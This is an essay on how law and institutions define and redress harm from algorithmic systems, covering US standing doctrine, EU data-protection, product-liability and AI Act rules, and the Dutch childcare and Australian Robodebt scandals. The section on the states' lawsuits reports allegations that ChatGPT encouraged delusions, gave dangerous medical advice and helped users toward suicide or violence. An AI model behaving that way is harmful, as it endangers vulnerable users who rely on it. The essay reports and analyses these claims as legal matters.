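The American constitution limits federal courts to genuine disputes, so plaintiffs must have "standing", which requires, among other things, a "concrete" harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, tested this by asking whether the harm has a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Physical injury and financial loss easily pass, and damage to reputation can too. Congress may give legal protection to a harm that already exists, but it may not turn something harmless into a harm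 by passing a law. If a factory in Maine illegally pollutes a neighbour's land, the neighbour can sue, but a stranger in Hawaii can't, even if Congress has tried to give everyone that right.

The nearest traditional counterpart to a false terrorist alert is defamation, and a statement is defamatory only if it reaches a third party. Kavanaugh compared the 6,332 unsent alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. The plaintiffs replied that TransUnion might have sent the alerts to a creditor at any time. Kavanaugh accepted that a serious, imminent risk can justify a court order to prevent harm, but said it can't justify damages if the harm never occurs. His example was a woman who has no reason to sue a reckless driver swerving behind her if she gets home safely.

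Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that courts had for centuries let people sue over a violation of their own legal rights without proving any further damage. A landowner could sue a trespasser who had broken nothing. Thomas accepted that people need to show more when they sue over a duty owed to the whole community, but he argued that TransUnion owed each consumer an accurate file. He also thought the risk of harm was large enough to meet the majority's own test, because TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the group's alerts within seven months. Justice Elena Kagan, who also dissented, questioned why the majority found the risk so speculative when TransUnion's business was selling credit reports. Unlike Thomas, she required a real harm or a risk of one, but she would usually defer to Congress about what qualifies.

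### What happened to the other 6,332

The lived-experience definition supports neither side completely. Like Kavanaugh, it gives no weight to a risk that never materialises. It also does not treat a violated right as a harm in itself, whereas Thomas comes closer to treating the violation as sufficient, even if it affects nobody's life.

But all 6,332 had asked for their credit file, and TransUnion had sent each of them a letter describing them as a potential match. Under the lived-experience definition, anyone frightened by that letter suffered harm, because a deployed system caused them an adverse experience, even if no creditor ever saw the alert. Thomas similarly wrote that common sense is enough to know that such a letter is harmful.

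The majority objected to the lack of evidence. Only Ramirez had testified about his experience, and nobody had shown that any other member of the group had opened the letters. Kavanaugh left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could be a concrete harm, since the plaintiffs had not claimed it. Their lawyers had sued for a standard sum per person, so they thought they didn't need to ask thousands of people what they had gone through. If the lawyers had gathered that testimony, some of the 6,332 might have had a stronger case.

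For the 1,853, the legal definition of harm is in one way wider than the definition based on lived experience. Some of them may never have learned that a creditor had seen the alert, and may have got their loan anyway. The Court still presumed that they were harmed, because a false accusation had reached someone else. Anyone in that position would not count as harmed on the narrow reading of "experience", which covers only what people feel or notice, but the broad reading can include them because they would have good reason to mind the accusation.

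### Fear and annoyance under European data protection law

European law accepts emotional harm more readily. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by an infringement of the regulation. Non-material damage includes distress and harm to reputation. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that national courts may not require such damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Claimants must still prove an infringement, actual damage, and a causal link between them.

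The CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) applied this to an ordinary embarrassment. A man applied for a job at a German bank through an online professional network. A bank employee meant to tell him that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to one of his former colleagues, who forwarded it to him. He said he feared that the former colleague might pass the information to other employers, and that he felt humiliated that someone in his profession knew his negotiations had failed. A regional court awarded him €1,000. A higher court overturned the award, holding that even if he had felt humiliated, this was not damage.

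Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether everyday feelings such as worry and annoyance could count as damage. In September 2025 the CJEU answered that they can, if claimants show that they have these feelings, "with their negative consequences", because of the infringement. It left German courts to decide whether this man had shown that.

German courts could take account of an order forbidding a repetition of the mistake when they set compensation. In the same judgment, the CJEU ruled that they may not do so under Article 82, because such an order prevents new damage but does not make up for what the person has already suffered. For the same reason, an operator that repairs or abandons a system after breaching the regulation would presumably still owe compensation. The amount can be small if the damage is slight, and an apology can be enough if national law allows it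 and it fully makes up for the damage. Judges may not increase the sum to punish the operator.

Six months later, the CJEU considered the limits of such claims in another German case, *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). A man living in Austria subscribed to an optician's newsletter and, 13 days later, asked what data the company held about him. The company refused to tell him, and he demanded at least €1,000. It accused him of doing this to many businesses to provoke refusals and collect compensation. The court held that uncertainty about what a company has done with one's data can be non-material damage. But alleging fear is not enough, and a national court must check whether the fear is well founded. People also cannot claim for a loss of control they caused themselves by handing over data in order to create a claim.

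Judges must therefore distinguish slight damage from no damage, which is difficult. Arpalı (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*, identifies the boundary between damage and ordinary inconvenience as the main problem now that there is no threshold. The lived-experience definition has the same problem. A proposal on the legal website Transformative Private Law would treat the exposure of someone's medical records as a harm to their dignity, and any resulting anxiety or identity theft as a separate, consequential harm. This would help people who react calmly to a serious intrusion. It would also move the law away from experience, because a court could find harm to dignity without asking how the person felt.

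If the GDPR had applied to TransUnion's files and their inaccuracy had breached it, a person who opened the letter and could prove a well-founded fear would have had a reasonable claim. Someone who never opened it would have struggled to show any damage. Article 82 therefore gives people who are upset a much better chance of compensation than American law does, but it offers little more to people who don't know what has happened to them. It also covers only breaches of the GDPR, so it doesn't help people who are made miserable by a system that handles their data lawfully.

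### Defective software and medically recognised damage

Another European Union law will soon cover harm from faulty software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It will apply to products put on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive it replaces will still cover older ones.

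A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect. The test takes account of the group the product is meant for and of foreseeable misuse, including by children, but not of what one particular user expected. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that a defect existed or caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely.

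The directive is much stricter about what counts as damage. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary, it covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes damage to psychological health, but only if it is "medically recognised". The directive's preamble adds that the condition should be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. The directive does not cover data used for professional purposes or property used only for work.

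Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability under the directive, which rules out many of the best-known algorithmic harms. A woman who becomes clinically depressed because of a defective chatbot could have a claim, but one rejected by a biased hiring tool could claim only if the rejection made her ill. Both may have claims under other laws, which the directive leaves in place. Even for a recognised injury, compensation for pain and suffering is available only if national law provides it.

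The directive has become more generous to claimants in other respects. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), it abolishes the old €500 minimum for property damage and the ceiling on a manufacturer's total liability. Legislators were therefore willing to compensate small property losses, but not psychological suffering that falls short of an illness.

It is unclear whether the directive covers harm from a chatbot's advice, because it counts software as a product but not information. The content of an e-book, for example, is not covered. If a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice, its manufacturer may argue that the user was harmed by information. The user may reply that a safe program would not have produced it. The user's argument seems stronger, since the text is the program's own output and the directive covers damage that software causes when it runs,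 but courts will have to decide.

### What operators have to report

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are, contains another definition of harm. It determines what companies must tell the authorities rather than what they must pay. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

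- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

These resemble the OECD's list of harms from AI incidents, but require greater severity. The third item is the most useful when people don't know they have been harmed. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, that is a serious incident even if none of them finds out. But the item covers only breaches of the law, so a painful but lawful experience doesn't qualify.

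The provider of a "high-risk" system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner in the most severe cases. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

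Critics object that risk categories of this kind overlook representational harm. The Act mostly classifies systems as high-risk when they are used for particular decisions, such as hiring or granting credit. An image generator that nearly always depicts doctors as white men makes no decision about anyone. It may break no law and is unlikely to damage one identifiable person's health. Its effect comes from millions of pictures, each of which may be harmless alone. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues more broadly in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the new European rules concentrate on material harm at the expense of immaterial and societal harm.

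The criticism fairly describes what the categories contain. But a reporting duty may not be the right remedy, because a provider can't sensibly report every stereotyped picture. Regular testing of a model's output would reveal more about a pattern of stereotyping than a collection of incidents would.

The table applies each definition to some of the cases from earlier sections, assuming the law covers the place and organisation concerned. The first column shows only whether the harm would be concrete enough to sue over, not whether the person would win.

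| Experience | Concrete harm in a US federal court | Damage under Article 82 | Damage under the Product Liability Directive | Serious incident under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software error cuts a woman's home care and she develops bed sores | Yes | Only if a breach of the GDPR caused them | Yes, if a defect caused them | Yes, if the harm to her health is serious |
| A patient spends an hour believing a false diagnosis of terminal cancer | Possibly, by analogy with older claims for emotional distress | Yes, if the false record breached the GDPR and she proves her fear | Not unless it makes her ill | Probably not |
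| An advertiser hides a flat from a renter because of her race, and she never finds out | Probably, but she doesn't know that she could sue | Only if the use of her data was unlawful and she can prove damage | No | Yes, if it breaks equality law |
| A voice assistant keeps misunderstanding its owner, who gets annoyed | Probably not | Only if a breach of the GDPR caused the annoyance | No | Probably not |
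| An image generator reinforces a stereotype | Probably not | Probably not | No | Only if it breaks a law that protects fundamental rights |

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

American courts will soon have to consider psychological harm from chatbots on a large scale. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Tech Policy Press, which reported these details in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026),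 says the company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

Everyone accepts that a suicide or a psychotic episode is a harm, but it is harder to establish that a chatbot caused it. A person who talks to a chatbot about suicide may already have been in danger, so OpenAI could argue that the outcome would have been the same without the chatbot. The family could answer that the chatbot's replies made a bad situation worse. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it.

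The states may be able to avoid part of this problem by alleging that a company misled the public, since that claim is about what the company said and whether it was true. American consumer protection laws often let an attorney general act against deception without proving how it affected each customer. This fits Kavanaugh's view that public officials, rather than private plaintiffs who have suffered no harm, should enforce general compliance with the law.

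The disadvantage is that a state can win such a case without establishing what any particular user went through. A court might order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties that go to the state. Someone who spent months in a delusion would still need to bring a private suit and prove causation. The states' suits could therefore change how a company behaves without settling how far the law recognises psychological harm.

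### The case for narrow definitions

The most obvious reason to define harm narrowly is that fear and humiliation are easy to allege and hard to disprove. The dispute over the optician's newsletter shows why businesses worry about invented claims. Requiring a doctor to certify an illness gives a court evidence beyond the claimant's word. It also protects honest claimants from a judge who finds their reaction excessive.

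Companies and their insurers also need to predict what they might have to pay for. A manufacturer can test whether its software injures people, but it can hardly anticipate everything that might upset someone. This is partly why European law judges a product's safety by what the public at large may expect. A developer liable for every adverse experience might withdraw a useful system, or refuse to offer it to the people it was most likely to upset.

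Small harms can also add up to a large liability, because one system may affect millions of people. If a company's mistake briefly annoys ten million users and each is entitled to €100, the company owes €1 billion. European legislators gave the risk of excessive litigation as a reason for excluding professional data from the Product Liability Directive.

These are good reasons for limiting compensation, but they don't show that the excluded experiences are harmless. Courts can respond to weak evidence by demanding better evidence, and to slight harm by awarding small sums, as European courts do under Article 82. Excluding whole categories takes less work, but it affects some people more than others. For example, someone who can't afford a doctor will find it harder to get a medical certificate, however ill they are.

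Predictability is also a weak defence for a company that already knows about a problem. TransUnion had lost a similar case before Ramirez sued, and the jury found its violations wilful. Thomas complained that the majority's decision might let TransUnion keep much of what it had earned from the alerts.

When one court defines harm narrowly, other institutions can still respond. Thomas pointed out that the limits on federal courts do not bind state courts, which may still hear claims like those of the 6,332 people. Regulators can fine an operator without finding a victim who meets the test for damages. Governments can also set up compensation schemes, as the Dutch and Australian governments did after automated systems wrongly accused people of owing the state money.

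## What has been done for people after harm was found?

Schemes like the Dutch and Australian ones are rare. The most common public response to harm from an algorithmic system is a statement by the organisation responsible, and few incidents lead to a reported payment.

### What usually follows an incident

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers simple software and public disputes. They identified 671 in which somebody took concrete action, such as paying a refund or redesigning a product, and used 200 of these to develop a list of ten kinds of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to check all 1,060 incidents for each kind.

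| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses that count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), lawsuits (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Removing content or recalling products (11%), design changes (11%), changes to law or policy (7%), discontinuing a product or feature (4%) |

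A statement counts as acknowledgment even if it denies everything. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, it published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Remedy includes fines, which normally go to the state. Only compensation gives money to the people harmed, and it occurred in 65 incidents. The sums varied widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its autocomplete suggestions had damaged. An American background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports.

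The 6% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't show what share of harmed people received money. One incident may involve a single entrepreneur or 400,000 benefit claimants, and in some disputes in the database nobody had an obvious claim to compensation. The entries rely mostly on news reports, which miss confidential settlements and often appear years before anyone is paid. On the other hand, the database over-represents famous cases, which are presumably the most likely to end in compensation.

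The language model also makes errors. In a test on 200 incidents, it got 87% of the actions right and 79% of the people or organisations behind them. Such errors matter most for rare actions. If the model wrongly found compensation in 2% of the roughly 1,000 incidents that had none, it would add about 20 false cases, almost a third of the 65 it counted. But errors on that scale could not account for the difference between 65 incidents with compensation and 541 with a statement.

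In the data, affected people mostly protest or sue, and hardly ever help decide on compensation or a new design. Xiao and colleagues count legal action by affected users in 84 incidents and by other affected people in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts do not support their statement that regulators and advocacy groups started lawsuits more often than the people directly affected. Few of the cases had been resolved by the time of the study.

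### How campaigns stop a system

Operators discontinued a product or feature in only 4% of those incidents. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reconstructs 40 campaigns against algorithmic systems, 24 of which ended with an operator abandoning the system, and divides the campaigns into six phases.

- **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists or that it is causing harm. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it.
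- **Diagnosis.** Critics collect evidence by testing the system or requesting records. Students in Pittsburgh used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing.
- **Dissemination.** Critics take what they have found to the public. Oregon halted a four-year pilot of a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a similar tool.
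- **Dialogue.** The operator responds, whether in court, in the press or on social media, and often begins with a denial.
- **Decision.** The operator repairs the system, abandons it or changes nothing, unless a court or regulator decides first. The company Epic, for example, rebuilt its software for predicting sepsis with different inputs and a different target after outside researchers found flaws.
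- **Death.** The operator winds the system down and either deals with its past decisions or leaves them in place.

Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones, so this is a description and not a set of instructions.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Chatbots were easy to switch off because nothing else depended on them. A formula for allocating benefits is much harder to remove because officials immediately need another way to make the same decisions. It helped if the operator announced its plans early. Missouri did, and it dropped its proposed home-care algorithm before anyone's hours had been cut. Press coverage, access for outside auditors and politicians willing to pass a ban also helped. Passing a ban took much less time than persuading a court that an old law applied.

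Private conversations tended to slow progress. A Zoom user posted on Twitter that the company's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin. After the post spread, Zoom invited the user to a call, and the user left convinced that the company took the problem seriously. The public never learned what, if anything, Zoom had promised. Some operators also had a strong reason to resist change, because they had bought the software to do what critics objected to. Some thought that rental agents or nurses had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut hours.

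The finding that 24 of 40 systems were abandoned is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases to cover many fields and needed enough public documents to build a timeline. Campaigns that no journalist noticed were therefore unlikely to be included. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned if just one of its users had dropped it. They counted PredPol, a predictive policing product, on this basis, though dozens of American cities had contracts with the company. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the product. The comparisons between fast and slow cases are also only suggestive, because the systems compared, such as a chatbot and a welfare formula, differ in many ways.

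### Past decisions usually stand

In most cases where an operator abandoned a system already in use, *The Fall of an Algorithm* found no sign that the operator had reconsidered past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, Amazon did not re-screen the CVs its hiring tool had rejected. Oregon did not reopen the child welfare cases it had closed.

Michigan's unemployment system shows that redress can take years even when reform is quick. The state brought back human review of fraud cases and passed a law to prevent similar failures. But Malik and colleagues report that the appeals procedure was so confusing that fewer people sought redress than expected, and that a lawsuit filed in 2015 was still unresolved at the time of writing. Michigan agreed to settle that suit for $20 million in October 2022, nine years after it began using the system.

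The best-known exception is the reversal of the British A-level grades. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers in England proposed, and the government restored them four days after students received their results. It could act quickly because the teachers' grades already existed and nobody had to apply or prove a loss. The students were also unusually easy to organise because hundreds of thousands of families had received the bad news on the same day. But some students had already lost a university place, and they did not always get it back when their grades were corrected.

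In Idaho, the state used a formula to cut the home-care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, claiming it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. People whose budgets had been cut were guaranteed their original amounts. For someone who needs help to get dressed, this is probably the most valuable remedy available because it restores the care itself, though it doesn't compensate for the time spent without that care.

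### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration helps parents pay for childcare with a benefit that can exceed €10,000 a year. It pays in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. In 2013, after reports that Bulgarian gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud, and the tax administration began using a model that gave each application a risk score. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the reviewing official received no explanation of why the model had selected the case.

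The model was only one of the ways officials selected families in the scandal. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their clients without first establishing whether any particular parent had done something wrong. However a family was selected, the most damaging step was the demand for repayment. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, or could not document it, the tax administration demanded the whole year's benefit back. Parents whom officials labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get a normal repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

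Officials had the power to turn a missing receipt into a debt of tens of thousands of euros, which parents had almost no way to contest. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Families lost homes, jobs and marriages under the pressure of the debts, and child protection services took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care. It is hard to tell how many of these children would have stayed at home without the scandal. Statistics Netherlands compared the families with others in similar circumstances and found no sign that the scandal had raised the rate of child protection measures, though an average can't rule out an effect on any one family.

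In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts, and concluded that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Later that month, the government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, even if the parent had lost less. Parents who had lost more could claim more from a separate committee. The government resigned in January 2021. It later cancelled or took over many of the parents' debts and added payments for their children.

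The flat sum addressed what people had lived through better than a refund could have. Parents did not have to put a monetary value on years of fear, or find the receipts whose absence had caused the trouble. But families with the greatest losses needed the slower procedure. Nearly 70,000 parents applied. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims, and thousands were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. Parents complained about the waiting and the incomplete files, and many still wanted to know why the tax administration had suspected them. They also had to apply to a body within the same ministry that had wronged them, so the redress left much of the original imbalance of power in place.

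The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality. Under the scheme Xiao and colleagues use, such a fine is a remedy, but one part of the state paid it to another and no parent received any of it.

### SyRI was a separate system

Accounts of the scandal sometimes confuse it with System Risk Indication (SyRI), a separate system that combined data from many government databases to flag people to be investigated for benefit or tax fraud. Municipalities had used SyRI in a few poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and two well-known writers sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

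*The Fall of an Algorithm* says the algorithm that the court stopped had falsely predicted benefit fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but this description fits the childcare scandal much better than SyRI. The SyRI judges ruled on whether the state could lawfully run the system, not on what it had done to particular people, and the case ended without compensation. The parents in the childcare scandal received money through a political decision, after years of work by lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament. Merging the two cases could give the false impression that a court stopped an algorithm and its victims were then compensated.

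### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the tax office's figures, which usually covered much longer periods. To make the two comparable, the software spread the tax office's figures evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The tax office has a record of A$13,000 for the year. Divided by 26 fortnights, this comes to A$500, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the false debt is

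13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600.

People could avoid the debt by explaining the difference, for example with payslips that might be several years old. If they didn't, the government decided they owed the money and could take it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, or send private debt collectors. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judge who approved the first settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the two sides.

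The arithmetic was simple, so the software can't have been the hard part to understand. A Senate inquiry heard that people who asked why they had a debt found staff unable to help, or received information that contradicted what they had been told before. One person, quoted in barnoldlaw (2022), felt "dejected, beaten, stomped on" and paid the full amount. A record of that payment would not distinguish this person from someone who agreed with the debt.

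### What officials knew

The first settlement rested on the belief that the government had blundered. Murphy wrote that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation, and he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He did think it should have been obvious that many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then made thousands of internal documents public. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes its findings at length. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and that the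 method of calculating overpayments would not change. The claim about the method was false, and the proposal did not mention averaging.

In early 2017, when the news was full of complaints, Alan Tudge, the minister then responsible, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The commission called this an abuse of power, made more serious because many of the people concerned depended on his department for their livelihood. It also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by then, but the government kept the scheme going for more than two and a half years afterwards.

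Robodebt is strong evidence that technical parts and power cause harm together. An average alone would only have been a reason to question someone's income. It became a debt because officials had made people on benefits responsible for disproving it. The debts kept coming because tribunals could correct individual cases while the government ignored what those decisions implied for the rest.

### What people went through

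Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when A$11,500 disappeared from her bank account overnight, even though she had already agreed to a payment plan. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the money equalled six months' wages and that without it she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. She considers herself lucky compared with others.

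Some people took out loans or sold their cars to pay, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. Many who objected to the first settlement described shame at being "wrongly branded 'welfare cheats'", in the judge's words, quoted in ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*. A refund cannot easily undo that shame, since friends and relatives who heard about the debt may never hear that it was false.

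Several people took their own lives after receiving debt notices. They included Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, whose mothers, Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, later campaigned for accountability. The royal commission found that the deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases but never to a substantive review of the debts, according to AAP's *minister officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

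### Two settlements

The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest, including legal costs. That averages less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. The claimants had also sued over stress, anxiety and stigma, but interest depends on how much money the government held and for how long. Someone who had paid A$2,000 from savings would get the same as someone who had skipped meals to pay it. Under the lived-experience definition, the settlement addressed only one part of the experience, being deprived of money.

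Two members of the class action used the commission's documents to challenge the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. If so, the government could be liable for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the settlement.

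| Situation | Payment under the new settlement |
|---|---|
| The government took money for a debt based on averaging, and the person owed nothing or less than it took | A$1,750 without further proof, or an individual assessment |
| The person faced such a debt but paid nothing, or turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid | A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss, or an individual assessment |
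| The person received a letter and supplied income details, and the government based any debt on those | Nothing |
| The person was close to someone whose death the debt contributed to, and developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result | An individual assessment |

An individual assessment can lead to much larger sums. It covers further financial losses, up to A$20,000 for suffering that followed from a financial loss or physical harm, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, for conduct that made the injury worse, have no upper limit. The settlement also includes bereaved relatives, even if they never had a debt themselves, which is unusual and fits the lived-experience definition well.

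The definition would also cover more harm than the settlement does. Somebody who spent weeks hunting for old payslips, afraid of being accused of fraud, had an adverse experience because of the system even if the government never raised an unlawful debt. The settlement excludes people in that position, and five people objected to this. Beach thought the exclusion fair because the government had done nothing unlawful to that group by averaging their income, but that reason concerns wrongs more than harms. People who were badly distressed but never ill also have a harder claim, since the settlement ties payments for suffering to a financial loss, a physical injury or a diagnosis.

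### What claimants still object to

By March 2026, claimants had lodged 467 objections to the new settlement, though many were about Robodebt itself. The most common specific complaint was that the sum was too small. One person pointed out that the scheme asks people to prove harm from a time when they were least able to afford doctors or keep records. Beach replied that the administrators would take a sensible approach to missing documents. He said that no amount of money could ever be adequate, but that he had to decide whether the settlement was a reasonable compromise, and he concluded that it was.

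The new settlement also requires people to register, and only about 34% of those eligible had done so. Beach declined to read this as either approval or dissatisfaction, since many of the people involved struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Around two-thirds will therefore receive nothing from the new settlement. Some of them presumably decided that A$1,000 was not worth filling in another government form. Any money left in the compensation fund goes back to the Commonwealth.

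About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the Robodebt settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. After the company that financed the litigation takes its A$35 million commission, the compensation fund will have enough for an average of about A$3,500 each. The company had asked for A$71.25 million, and Caulfield (2026), in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, reports that it has appealed. A higher commission would leave less for claimants because it comes out of the same fund.

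The Australian fixed payments are much smaller than the Dutch ones. A$1,750 is roughly €1,000, a thirtieth of what a recognised Dutch parent received. This is partly because the Dutch demands were usually much larger and the Australian scheme affected about ten times as many people. The Australian payments also came from a lawsuit, in which the amount reflects the risk of losing, while the Dutch government chose its figure under intense political pressure a few months before an election.

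Money also does not settle who was responsible. In *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The royal commission had criticised Morrison for failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed, but that failure is not corruption. Morrison says that the advice he received was wrong and that he was entitled to rely on it.

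The anti-corruption body did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. De Somerville called this "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The body also made no recommendations, on the grounds that the royal commission's recommendations for improving processes had already been implemented. Better processes may well protect future claimants, but they do not make anybody answer for what had happened, which is what De Somerville was asking for.

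Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, complained that no Australian minister had lost their job over Robodebt, whereas the Dutch government had resigned. The Dutch resignation was a stronger acknowledgment of responsibility, but it had limited consequences for the politicians, because an election was already due two months later and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it. Rutte went on to lead the next government.

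In September 2026 the Australian parliament passed a law to protect the new payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The payments will be tax-free and will not count as income when the government calculates benefits, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, published when ministers announced the plan. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On that schedule, someone with a serious claim over a debt from 2016 will have waited about twelve years. On the same page, Services Australia, which runs the benefits system, reminds people on income support to report any change in their bank balance, including changes caused by the compensation.
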